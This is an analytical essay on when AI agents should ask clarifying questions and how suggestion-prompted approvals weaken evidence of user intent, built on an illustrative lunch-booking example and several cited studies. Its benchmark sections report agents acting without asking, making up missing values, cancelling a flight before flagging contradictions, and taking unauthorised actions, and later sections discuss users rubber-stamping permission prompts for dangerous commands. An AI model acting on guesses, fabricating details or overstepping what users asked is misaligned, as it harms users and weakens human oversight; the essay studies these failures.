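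Maximising information gain can waste questions on details that don't affect the decision. That risk is smaller here because the goals describe what the user wants done, so most of their details probably matter. The larger obstacle is that training requires the true goal. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give only noisy or incomplete feedback, and a deployed assistant is never given the written goal.

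The results also show that ambiguity may cause only a small share of an agent's failures. An agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, succeeded in 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions and no clarifier, and in only 18% when the researchers gave it the full goal from the start. Better questions can't help such an agent much, because it fails most tasks even with the full goal.

### Whether current agents ask when they should

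*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. One task in each pair was complete and consistent, so the agent should act. The other was identical except for one change that made acting wrong, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or a failed tool, so the agent should ask or refuse. An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can't expect more than 25%.

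The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting.

Two of the eight categories concern the user's intent directly. Averaged over the 17 models, agents got 51% of pairs right when a necessary detail was missing and 39% when the instruction was ambiguous. They did best, at 67%, when they lacked a suitable tool, perhaps because a missing tool is easier to notice than a second meaning in a sentence. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so each model's score within a category is imprecise.

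Agents also failed to adjust to the type of task. They correctly held back in 58.5% of cases where the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of cases where they only had to report information. An agent that weighed the consequences of mistakes would normally be more cautious about making changes. Similarly, in the earlier tests of unauthorised actions, agents were barely more restrained when their actions would harm someone.

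*AgentAbstain* counts both asking and refusing as correct, so it doesn't show how well agents choose between them. "I can't book this" scores as well as "Which Friday do you mean?", although the second is far more useful. Language models generated the tasks, but three human reviewers judged 94 to 98% of a sample to be well designed.

Liu and colleagues discuss several related benchmarks with similar results. In Noisy-ToolBench, which removes necessary information from requests, agents made up the missing values instead of asking. AbstentionBench contains about 35,000 questions that have no proper answer, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem of models answering them anyway. HiL-Bench tests whether agents turn to a human when their instructions are incomplete. AskBench also uses reinforcement learning to train models to decide when to ask.

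More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. The REVOIR paper tested an ordinary reasoning agent based on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of effort. Its correctness improved only slightly and unevenly with more effort, and above the "low" setting it asked very few questions. Other models showed a similar pattern. The paper suggests that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer under the interpretation they have already chosen, not to consider whether the user meant something else. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from the number of questions rather than from an analysis of the reasoning.

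### When in a task to ask

A question can lose its value if the agent asks it too late. In one *AgentAbstain* task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, when the user's answer could no longer affect whether to cancel. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures occurred after the agent had seen the relevant evidence in a tool's output, so it had a chance to stop.

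Asking too early can be wasteful, because the agent may be about to find the answer itself. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance the calendar shows a meeting on Friday that the user can't move, and that each question carries a penalty of 0.1. If the lunch assistant asks before looking, it always incurs that penalty. If it looks first, it needs to ask only 70% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.07. The best time to ask is therefore usually after any lookups that carry no penalty, but before the first step that is hard to undo and depends on the answer.

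Deng and colleagues' clarifier follows the first half of this rule, since it asks only after seeing the result of an action. When the researchers varied the maximum number of questions, the average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that too many exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent. If so, asking a question can make the agent less likely to succeed even when the user doesn't mind answering.

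Over a longer period, an early question can be more useful than a late one because the assistant can reuse the answer. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated household robot that helps the same or different people over several days. Before each of its twelve daily decisions, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do or what specific help they need, and it stores the answers. Trained with reinforcement learning, it gave more accurate help than robots that never asked and had to learn people's routines by trial and error.

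He and colleagues measure the balance between help and interruption with a single number:

clarification utility = number of correct actions / (number of decisions + number of questions)

A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. One more question raises the score only if it adds more than 0.6 correct actions. If the robot's confidence is 0.6 at every step, a perfect answer adds only 0.4 correct actions on average at the current step, so asking lowers the score unless the answer also helps later. The score also counts all questions equally and all correct actions equally, so a robot guided by it would be no more careful when handling a hot pan than when handling a cushion.

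The lunch assistant could ask a reusable question, such as "Do you generally want to accept lunches with your team?" If the answer improved each of the next ten decisions by 0.03, the total gain would be 0.3, which would justify an interruption that the gain from a single invitation could not. However, an answer to such a general question may be less reliable than one about a particular Friday, given the results on email assistance.

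## What a yes is worth when the system made the suggestion

"Shall I book it?" shows which answer the assistant expects, and busy people often tap yes to such a question without reading it. A tap like that is a *suggestion-shaped signal*, a reaction whose probability depends on what the system proposed as well as on what the user wants. The same user might have tapped yes if the assistant had instead asked "Shall I keep Friday free?"

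### Automatic acceptance

Let q be the *automatic acceptance rate*, the chance that a user accepts a suggestion without considering it. With probability 1 − q, the user considers it and answers with the usual error rate, e.

A user who wants the lunch says yes automatically with probability q, or after considering it with probability (1 − q)(1 − e). A user who doesn't want it says yes automatically just as often, or by mistake with probability (1 − q)e. Therefore

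likelihood ratio of a yes = [q + (1 − q)(1 − e)] / [q + (1 − q)e]

If e is 0.1 and q is 0.3, this is 0.93/0.37 = 2.51, compared with 9 for a neutral question. The automatic yeses add the same amount to the top and the bottom of the fraction, which pulls it towards 1.

A no keeps its full force. In this model nobody says no automatically, so a no has probability (1 − q)(1 − e) from a user who doesn't want the lunch and (1 − q)e from one who does. The factor 1 − q cancels, and a no still divides the odds by 9, however often users accept without thinking. The table starts from a confidence of 0.6 and an error rate of 0.1. (All the lunch numbers remain illustrative.)

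| Automatic acceptance rate q | Likelihood ratio of a yes | p after a yes | p after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.931 | 0.143 |
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 0.878 | 0.143 |
| 0.3 | 2.51 | 0.790 | 0.143 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.692 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.620 | 0.143 |

For the ordinary lunch, if the assistant can't ask again, the correction doesn't change what it does after a yes, because 0.931 and 0.790 are both above the threshold of 0.625. But suppose the restaurant requires the non-refundable deposit, and the user taps yes to "Shall I book it?" and then boards a plane. The threshold is now 0.893. An assistant that ignores q has a confidence of 0.931 and pays. At q = 0.3 the correct confidence is 0.790, at which paying is worth −0.05 and letting the table go is worth 0.53. The assistant should therefore let the table go, even if the yes gives it permission to pay.

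With a starting confidence of 0.6, an automatic acceptance rate of only about 7% is enough to cause this mistake, because it brings the confidence after a yes below 0.893. At 30%, an assistant that asks about the deposit and does whatever the user says gets an average of 0.235, even if asking carries no penalty, compared with 0.64 if it never asks and lets the table go.

The formula uses the same rate of automatic acceptance for all users, whatever they want. But someone who dreads the lunch may look at the question more carefully than someone who is happy to go. If the rate is 0.3 for users who want the lunch and 0.15 for those who don't, a yes is worth about 4 and raises the confidence to 0.856, which is higher than 0.790 but still too low for the deposit.

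### Why a higher threshold is a poor substitute

A designer who knows that users accept too readily might leave the belief uncorrected and require more confidence before the assistant acts. This can work perfectly for a product with one prompt and one action. Paying the deposit requires odds of 8.33. At q = 0.3, one yes should multiply the odds by 2.51, so the odds before the yes must be at least 3.32. Without the correction, the yes multiplies those odds by 9, which gives 29.8, or a confidence of 0.968. After exactly one yes, a threshold of 0.968 on the uncorrected belief therefore leads to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.893 on the corrected one.

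But the equivalent threshold depends on how the assistant reached its confidence. It is 0.991 after two independent yeses, and still 0.893 if the confidence didn't come from a reaction to a suggestion. An assistant that always used 0.968 would fail to pay the deposit when a user's unprompted message had raised its confidence to 0.95, even though that is above 0.893. It would also wrongly pay if its confidence started at 0.5 and the user said yes twice, because its uncorrected confidence would be 0.988, although the corrected one is only 0.863.

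So the higher threshold is too strict in one case and too lenient in the other. Correcting the likelihood ratio fixes both problems, and the threshold can then reflect only how harmful errors would be. The correction requires an estimate of q, which a designer has to get from real cases.

### When the user accepts everything for a while

Two independent yeses raise a confidence of 0.6 to a corrected 0.905, just enough for the deposit. But the yeses may not be independent. Someone who is in a hurry or tired of prompts will probably accept one suggestion after another until their mood changes.

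Suppose automatic acceptance lasts for a whole session. With probability q the user accepts every suggestion, and otherwise they consider each one and make independent errors. If the assistant suggests the lunch n times and gets n yeses, their combined likelihood ratio is

[q + (1 − q)(1 − e)ⁿ] / [q + (1 − q)eⁿ]

At q = 0.3 and e = 0.1, the ratio rises from 2.51 after one yes to 2.82 after two, then falls to 2.69 after three, 2.38 after five and 1.81 after ten. Even the peak ratio raises confidence only from 0.6 to 0.809, so no run of yeses can justify the deposit.

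The ratio falls because a user who considers every question will sometimes say no by mistake, even if they want the lunch. An unbroken run of yeses is therefore evidence that the user isn't reading the questions. In this example, the probability that the user is accepting everything rises from 0.3 at the start to 0.55 after five yeses and 0.67 after ten.

The assistant can learn more about the lunch when the user refuses a different suggestion. If the user turns down a suggested dentist appointment in the same session, they can't be accepting everything, so their yes to the lunch is worth 9 again and the confidence is 0.931. This assumes the user's attention stays constant through the session, which is only roughly true of real people.

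### Accepting a suggestion that isn't worth correcting

Some users knowingly accept a poor suggestion. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) explains why this can be rational. A person could write an email that matches their wishes exactly, but they will accept a slightly worse draft from an AI system if it saves enough time. Ideally, users spell out only the preferences that are worth the time to communicate and let the system guess the rest.

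Park and colleagues make this argument in their introduction. Their formal model instead covers how many questions the system should ask before it produces anything. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, and the system asks about k of them and guesses the others. The user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals vary somewhat. If 90% of users belong to one group and there are few preferences to learn, average utility is highest when the system asks nothing and gives everyone what the majority likes.

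Users in the model can't send the result back. If they could, some of the minority would probably still keep a result that suits them badly, based on the argument in the introduction, because fixing it would take too long. A system that treated their acceptance as approval would wrongly infer that they share the majority's taste.

The private hold on Friday shows how little an acceptance like this can tell the assistant. To a user who doesn't want the lunch, the hold is worth 0.9 and an empty calendar is worth 1. Suppose the assistant's notice has an OK button, but removing the hold means opening the calendar, and that effort subtracts 0.2. This user will tap OK, because removing the hold would gain them only 0.1. A user who wants the lunch will tap OK too, so the yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the confidence stays at 0.6, even though every user read the notice and nobody made a mistake.

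The yes does limit the harm. If the user understood the suggestion, they lose no more by keeping the hold than by removing it, which is 0.2. That is a good reason to keep the hold but not to pay the deposit, because this user would lose 5 on an unwanted table. Before it pays, the assistant needs an answer to a question about the deposit itself, because a wrong yes there would hurt enough for the user to bother correcting it.

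A designer can therefore also make acceptances more informative by making corrections easier. If removing the hold took one tap, an effort of 0.05, users who didn't want the lunch would remove it, and most of those who kept it would want the lunch. Easier corrections don't reduce automatic acceptance in the same way, because a user who never considers the suggestion won't notice how easy it is to change.

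*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when corrections take more effort. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked "Is this correct?", which is close to "Shall I book it?". The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand, including some wrong ones. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

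The people who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work did cause overreliance, as the paper says, but it also discouraged mistaken objections. For a system that treats these reactions as signals, the extra work made a yes weaker evidence and probably made a no stronger. The researchers describe the tendency to avoid work as weak.

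### What silence is worth

Some assistants announce "I'll book Friday lunch unless you object" and treat silence as consent. The formula for a yes also covers this case if q is the chance that the user never considers the notice, and users who do consider it respond wrongly at the usual error rate. If nine users in ten never consider it, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.09 and raises the confidence from 0.6 to 0.620.

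That share is plausible for a notice that is easy to miss. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied a browser extension that adjusts a person's YouTube Shorts feed to their written preferences, such as wanting more science videos. When the extension was confident that a video matched a preference, it showed a small indicator that the user could open to confirm or correct the match. When it was unsure, it asked directly whether the user wanted more videos like this one.

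Eight people used the extension in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days and swiped past 72.3% of its 506 prompts. They gave feedback that the extension could act on for 35 of the 104 uncertain matches (33.7%), but for 30 of the 335 confident ones (9.0%). They may have looked at some of the other confident matches and agreed without responding, so 91% is an upper limit on the share of confident matches they never considered.

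In 7 of the 30 responses to confident matches, the user said the match was wrong. If the other 305 matches were wrong equally often, about 70 errors went unreported. The true number may be lower, because people probably respond more readily to mistakes, but there is no way to tell from the silence alone. The extension sensibly treats a swipe as no feedback.

Barua and colleagues conclude that users were more inclined to respond when the system expressed uncertainty. That may be right, but uncertain matches came with a direct question and confident ones with a small indicator, so the question's prominence alone could explain the difference. The uncertain matches were also closer to the borderline, where users had more to correct. The study had only eight participants, so a few talkative people could account for much of the result.

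However, a no keeps its full value as evidence only if users have to choose it deliberately. In the study, users closed the extension's suggestions of new preferences without comment in 34 of 67 cases. Many people close pop-ups by reflex, just as others accept them. If an assistant counted a closed window as a no, these automatic refusals would weaken a no in the same way that automatic acceptances weaken a yes.

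### How readily people accept wrong suggestions

People accept wrong suggestions more often when the error is harder to see. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelling, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. When spotting the error required applying the rules for what counts as an emission, they caught only 31%.

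Most of the people who missed that last kind of error probably weren't accepting automatically. They spent nearly a minute on each figure, whether it was right or wrong, so many of them seem to have looked and misjudged. In the model, these mistakes count toward the error rate, e, not q. The distinction affects the remedy, because removing the suggestion might reduce automatic acceptance but wouldn't teach anyone the rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, which fits difficulty better than laziness as an explanation.

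Beck and colleagues had also surveyed some of the participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. A system that uses the same q for all users will therefore give too much weight to a yes from an enthusiast and too little to one from a sceptic.

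Experts follow wrong suggestions too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from an AI system. In each round, they judged half the images under time pressure. The AI predictions improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one by following wrong advice. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11%.

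This 7% counts only cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI system was wrong, so it is not an estimate of q. The chance of following any given piece of wrong advice could be much higher. But some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because people often change their answer when they judge the same thing twice, and the experts never repeated the task without AI.

The experiment is also useful for answers that are numbers, where a suggestion can shift the answer without replacing it. Researchers measure the shift as the weight of advice:

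weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose the user would have chosen 1 p.m. for the lunch, but the assistant proposes noon and the user settles on 12.30, so the weight is 0.5. If the assistant took 12.30 as independent evidence that the user likes early lunches, it would partly be counting its own suggestion. It could recover the original preference by dividing the 30 minutes between its suggestion and the final time by one minus the weight. This gives 60 minutes after noon, or 1 p.m. But if it assumed a weight of 0.3, it would get about 12.43, so the correction depends on estimating the weight accurately.

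In the experts' final estimates, the AI prediction had nearly as much influence as their own first estimate, and its influence increased under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to a number they have just seen. That label is too strong for the average result because, as they note, giving half the weight to well-intentioned, independent advice is generally reasonable, and people usually give it only about 30%. The increase under time pressure is more worrying, because the advice didn't improve when the experts had to hurry.

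Users may also be harder to sway than pathologists, because they normally know more about their own plans than an assistant does, whereas a pathologist can learn something about the tissue from an AI system. But someone with no strong preference between noon and 1 p.m. has little reason to resist a suggestion, so the shift could be just as large. Neither the emissions study nor the pathology study can settle this, because participants in both answered questions about facts.

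*From Weights to Words* comes closer, because its participants reacted to statements about their own preferences. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked 449 people to make 20 choices between pairs of films and 450 others to make 20 choices in moral dilemmas. In some conditions, the system followed each choice with three inferences, for example that the person likes emotional depth. One group could only affirm or remove each inference. Another could change its level on a five-point scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The researchers then measured how much this feedback improved predictions of other choices, compared with using the choices alone:

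| Feedback on the system's inferences | Change in accuracy, films | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | −0.7 points | +4.5 points |
| Choose a level | +2.6 points | +2.3 points |

Affirming and removing inferences about films didn't improve predictions of people's choices, yet people clearly preferred the preference profile that included this feedback to the one without it. So users can approve of a system's description of them even when it doesn't predict their choices any better. The profiles they judged used different settings from those behind the accuracy figures, so the comparison is less direct. There isn't enough evidence to blame automatic acceptance, since the same format worked best for moral dilemmas and the study didn't check how carefully people read the statements.

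### When showing the guess helps

An experiment with a robot arm suggests that a system should share its guesses, although these results might suggest otherwise. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered the arm with a game controller to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The robot inferred which object the person was aiming for and blended its own movement towards that object with theirs. It either gave no sign of its guess, highlighted the object on a screen, or named it aloud. In some of the conditions where it revealed its guess, it also gave its confidence in the alternatives.

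In both tasks, when people could see or hear which goal the robot had inferred, that goal matched their own for more of the time. It also changed less often, which the researchers interpret as people needing fewer corrections. All the displays had these effects, with no significant differences between them. They all used the same inference method, so the improvement came from how people steered once they knew what the robot had inferred.

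The robot's guess also matched people's goals better, so it can't have become steadier mainly because they gave in to the robot. The researchers could check the match because they had told people which objects to move. But the assigned goals also limit what the result shows about lunches, because someone told to recycle a bottle can't decide that a can is good enough. Someone who only mildly prefers Tuesday may well settle for Friday.

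The robot also had a different signal, because people had to keep steering whether or not its guess was right, which gave it evidence that didn't depend on anyone pressing "accept". A calendar assistant that shows its guess and waits for a tap has no such evidence. It would be closer to the robot if it displayed "Lunch on Friday?" while the user was already browsing the calendar and kept learning from where they looked. Even then, it should allow for the chance that the display had changed what they looked at.

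Showing the robot's full set of probabilities had no consistent benefit over showing only its best guess. Most people preferred to see the full set in the simple shelving task, but only the best guess in the cluttered recycling task. This casts doubt on whether adding "60% confident" to a prompt will get users to consider it more carefully.

### Choosing between a question and a suggestion

For the ordinary lunch at a confidence of 0.6, a neutral question with an error rate of 0.1 adds 0.284 to the value of the decision, before subtracting the burden of asking. "Shall I book it?" adds 0.187 if q is 0.3. In the 70% of cases where the user considers the suggestion, this question is as good as the neutral one. In the other 30%, the user says yes without considering it and the assistant books the lunch, which is on average 0.04 worse than doing nothing.

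The gap is 0.097, so the suggestion is the better choice if it saves the user more than that in effort. If the effort of answering is 0.15 for a neutral question, which might take more reading, and 0.03 for a one-tap suggestion, the neutral question has a net value of 0.134 and the suggestion 0.157. If the effort is instead 0.10 and 0.05, the neutral question is better, with 0.184 against 0.137.

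When the deposit is at stake, the suggestion is worth nothing, and no saving can make it worthwhile. A yes raises the confidence only to 0.790, so the assistant should let the table go whatever the user answers. A neutral question is worth 0.124 because a yes to it raises the confidence to 0.931.

These figures are generous to the neutral question, because they assume that users who would have accepted a suggestion automatically will think once there is nothing to accept. They might ignore the question instead, or tap one of the answers at random. The next table compares the possibilities at a confidence of 0.6, again leaving out the cost of asking:

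| Wording and users' behaviour | Value for the ordinary lunch | Value for the non-refundable table |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, everyone considers it | 0.284 | 0.124 |
| Neutral question, 30% ignore it | 0.199 | 0.087 |
| Neutral question, 30% tap at random | 0.193 | 0 |
| "Shall I book it?", 30% accept automatically | 0.187 | 0 |
| "Shall I leave Friday free?", 30% accept automatically | 0.199 | 0.087 |

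If inattentive users tap at random, the neutral question is barely better than the suggestion for the ordinary lunch and equally useless for the deposit. If they ignore the question, the assistant gets fewer answers, but each one keeps its full likelihood ratio of 9. A neutral question should therefore be easy to skip, because requiring an answer will lead some inattentive users to tap at random.

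The question in the last row, "Shall I leave Friday free?", is still a suggestion, but users who accept automatically now get the harmless action. A refusal remains full-strength evidence, so a user who overrides the suggestion and chooses to book gives a signal worth 9, which is enough to justify the deposit. The drawback is that some users who want the lunch will agree to leave Friday free without reading the question, and will then have to accept the invitation by hand or lose the table. This wording is the better choice when an unwanted booking is much worse than a missed one.

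## How repeated suggestions can lock in a wrong reading

If an assistant books an unwanted lunch because the user carelessly said yes, the mistake is small. But if the assistant also learns from that yes, it becomes more likely to make the same suggestion again, and it will count the next careless yes as further confirmation. *Lock-in* occurs when a system becomes more confident in a wrong reading because its own suggestions produce the signals that confirm it.

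Suppose the lunch becomes a weekly event that the user never wants to attend. Every week the assistant asks "Shall I book it?" and updates its confidence that the user wants the weekly lunch, starting from 0.6. The user's wish stays the same throughout. (All the lunch numbers are still illustrative.)

### When the belief drifts the wrong way

The assistant judges that the user probably wants the lunch, so it suggests booking it. If the user's reply raises its confidence, the assistant is even more likely to suggest booking lunch again the following week.

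Suppose the system ignores automatic acceptance and treats every reply as a considered answer with an error rate of 0.1. A yes then multiplies the odds by 9 and a no divides them by 9. Changes over many weeks are easier to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplication becomes addition. Each yes adds 2.197 and each no subtracts the same amount, so the belief rises on average if the user says yes more than half the time.

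A user who doesn't want the lunch says yes with probability q + (1 − q)e. This exceeds one half when q is above

critical acceptance rate = (0.5 − e) / (1 − e)

The critical rate is 0.444 for an error rate of 0.1 but only 0.286 for an error rate of 0.3, because mistaken yeses already add more support for the wrong reading.

At q = 0.6, the user accepts 64% of the unwanted suggestions, and the log-odds rise by an average of 0.615 a week. After ten weeks, the average has risen from 0.405 to 6.56, or a confidence of about 0.999. About 73% of users accept at least six of the ten suggestions, which puts the assistant's confidence at 0.992 or higher.

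An assistant that uses the right q draws the opposite conclusion from the same replies. It counts a yes as a factor of 1.5, which adds only 0.405 to the log-odds, while a no still subtracts 2.197. Its log-odds therefore fall by an average of 0.53 a week.

| Automatic acceptance rate q | Chance of a yes to the unwanted lunch | Average weekly change in log-odds, ignoring q | Average weekly change, using the right q |
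|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −1.76 | −1.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.97 | −1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | −0.18 | −0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | +0.62 | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | +1.41 | −0.25 |

The last column is negative in every row because a learner that knows how probable each reply is under each intent moves towards the truth on average, as long as the replies carry any information. It moves more slowly when users are less attentive.

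### Committing before the errors average out

A q below 0.444 doesn't protect the user if the assistant stops asking too soon. Suppose it still ignores automatic acceptance and keeps asking until one answer leads by a fixed number. If yes leads, it books the lunch every week without asking, and if no leads, it never offers the lunch again. The table gives the chance that it settles on booking a lunch the user doesn't want:

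| Automatic acceptance rate q | Stops after the first reply | Stops at a lead of two | Stops at a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 42% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 76% | 85% |

At q = 0.4, the drift is toward the right reading, but it is so weak that the assistant often settles on the wrong one by chance. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two raises the average number of suggestions from 4.0 to 8.8 and lowers the risk of settling on the wrong reading only from 42% to 38%. At q = 0.6, waiting for more replies increases that risk. Once the assistant books without asking, it gets no more replies that could correct it.

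Committing early is much less dangerous if the assistant uses the right q. For a user who doesn't want the lunch, its odds then stay the same on average from week to week. (At q = 0.6, a yes multiplies them by 1.5 in 64% of weeks and a no divides them by 9 in the other 36%, for an average factor of 1.) Odds that start at 1.5 can therefore reach 99, a confidence of 0.99, for at most 1.5/99 of these users, or about 1.5%. This limit holds for any q, if the assistant knows it and the replies are independent.

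### How a stricter threshold can degrade the answers

A designer who worries about wrong commitments might raise the action threshold. The assistant then asks more often, and if users tire of the questions, q may go up. The next table shows how many yeses in a row an assistant that uses the right q needs, starting from 0.6:

| Automatic acceptance rate q | What one yes is worth | Yeses needed for 0.90 | Yeses needed for 0.98 |
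|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.29 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.04 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 9 |

At q = 0.2, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 takes only one more yes. But if the extra questions push q up to 0.4, reaching 0.98 takes five yeses, and at 0.6 it takes nine. An assistant that ignores q does worse. If it waits for a lead of three instead of two and the extra questions raise q from 0.4 to 0.6, its risk of settling on the unwanted lunch rises from 42% to 85%.

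The best current evidence on whether more questions make people less careful comes from AI agents that ask for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. We can't infer q from that figure alone, because most of the commands are probably safe and users should approve them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they don't accept everything. A plan is a larger decision that comes up less often, but it also gives people more to disagree with.

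A controlled test in the same post is closer to the lunch problem. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share who did was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The direction of the drift depends only on how often people accept suggestions they don't want, whatever the reason. The testers here did so 86% of the time, so a system that treated their approvals as deliberate choices would quickly conclude that they wanted dangerous commands. If the error rate were 0.1, the results would imply a q of about 0.81 early on and 0.94 after 50 prompts. But some testers probably read the command and didn't recognise the danger, which would make the error rate higher and q lower. The testers also had little to lose, because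 they weren't working on their own projects. The rise in q might partly reflect a change in who was left, if people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so independent evidence is important.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found lower rates. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action without recommending approval. When every action needed approval, participants approved 40.3% of the prompts for those seven actions. When a model handled some actions automatically, they approved 46.1%. When they had first set standing rules such as "ask me before spending money", they approved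 66.8% of the prompts they saw for those actions.

Only the last figure is above one half, but that group saw an action only if its own rules required a prompt, so the three groups judged slightly different sets of actions. People may also want an action that nobody asked for. Between 84% and 100% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% to 48% approved a public post about the user's travels. The rates therefore overstate how often people accept things they don't want.

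The study also provides no evidence that a few more prompts tire people out. The group with the most prompts, 18 per person, had the lowest approval rate. But people spent only about two minutes on the decisions, and fatigue may take longer to develop.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents that ask for permission. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Another 47.7% said they read requests carefully, though people probably overestimate their own diligence. Some users switch the prompts off entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found automatic approval in 80 of them, which it attributes to users facing hundreds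 of prompts in a session. For those users q is 1, and an approval carries no information about the particular action.

These studies make a q above 0.444 plausible for frequent, routine prompts. But none of them followed one person through repeated suggestions of the same unwanted thing, so they don't show that q would be that high for a weekly lunch question.

### What recommender systems showed

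Recommender systems had this problem well before AI assistants did. They learn what people like from what people choose, but people tend to choose from what the system shows them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, a user picked one item based on their own estimate of its value and its position in the recommended list. The system then learned from these choices.

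In the simulation, users' behaviour became more alike, and repeated retraining strengthened this effect without making users correspondingly better off. The users who got the least value from their choices were also those whose behaviour converged the most. Nobody's preferences changed, so the convergence came from the feedback loop between choices and recommendations.

Later studies disagree about how such loops affect an individual's choices. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase data and reported that each person's purchases became more varied while overall demand concentrated on a few popular items. A follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), contradicted the finding about individuals. Its simulated users pick from the recommended list with a fixed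 probability, the adoption rate, which plays the same role as q. Users with a higher adoption rate could appear to have more varied consumption at the end of the simulations. But when the researchers held the adoption rate constant and followed users over time, individual variety fell with every recommender they tried, for both Amazon purchases and music on Last.fm.

The simulation may exaggerate how much the recommender narrows users' choices. When simulated users choose without a recommendation, 40% of the items they consider come from their own history and another 40% from what is popular with everyone, which could narrow their choices anyway. The follow-up reviews experiments on real platforms, some of which found that recommendations broaden what people consume and others that they narrow it.

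Someone who gets only jazz may like only jazz, so a narrow range of recommendations doesn't prove that the system has misread them. The older, simpler point that choices made from a system's own recommendations are poor evidence of what people would have chosen without them has better support.

### When people learn from the system too

In the weekly lunch example, only the assistant learns. People who talk to chatbots also change their own beliefs, so an error can pass back and forth between person and chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with N − 1 people and one AI system, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps getting their own noisy measurements. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements.

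In the model, the AI system's estimate incorporates people's earlier beliefs, but people treat it as independent of their own. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI system then learns from that inflated confidence and broadcasts it again.

How far this goes depends on two weights. The first, λ₁, is how much of a person's stated certainty the AI system accepts, and the second, λ₂, is how much of the AI system's certainty a person accepts. A weight of 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's belief converges to the truth if

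(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

and that above this value it almost surely never does. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for each person's private average, which always converges; it must mean the belief that combines the private measurements with what others report.) Each round trip between the people and the AI system multiplies the echo of old beliefs by the quantity on the left, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. If the quantity is above 1, the echo grows exponentially and early errors drown out everything that comes later.

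With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for this kind of lock-in. With one user and one assistant, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other's belief more than its own. The lunch assistant reaches a false belief for a different reason, which is that it misjudges how much evidence a yes provides.

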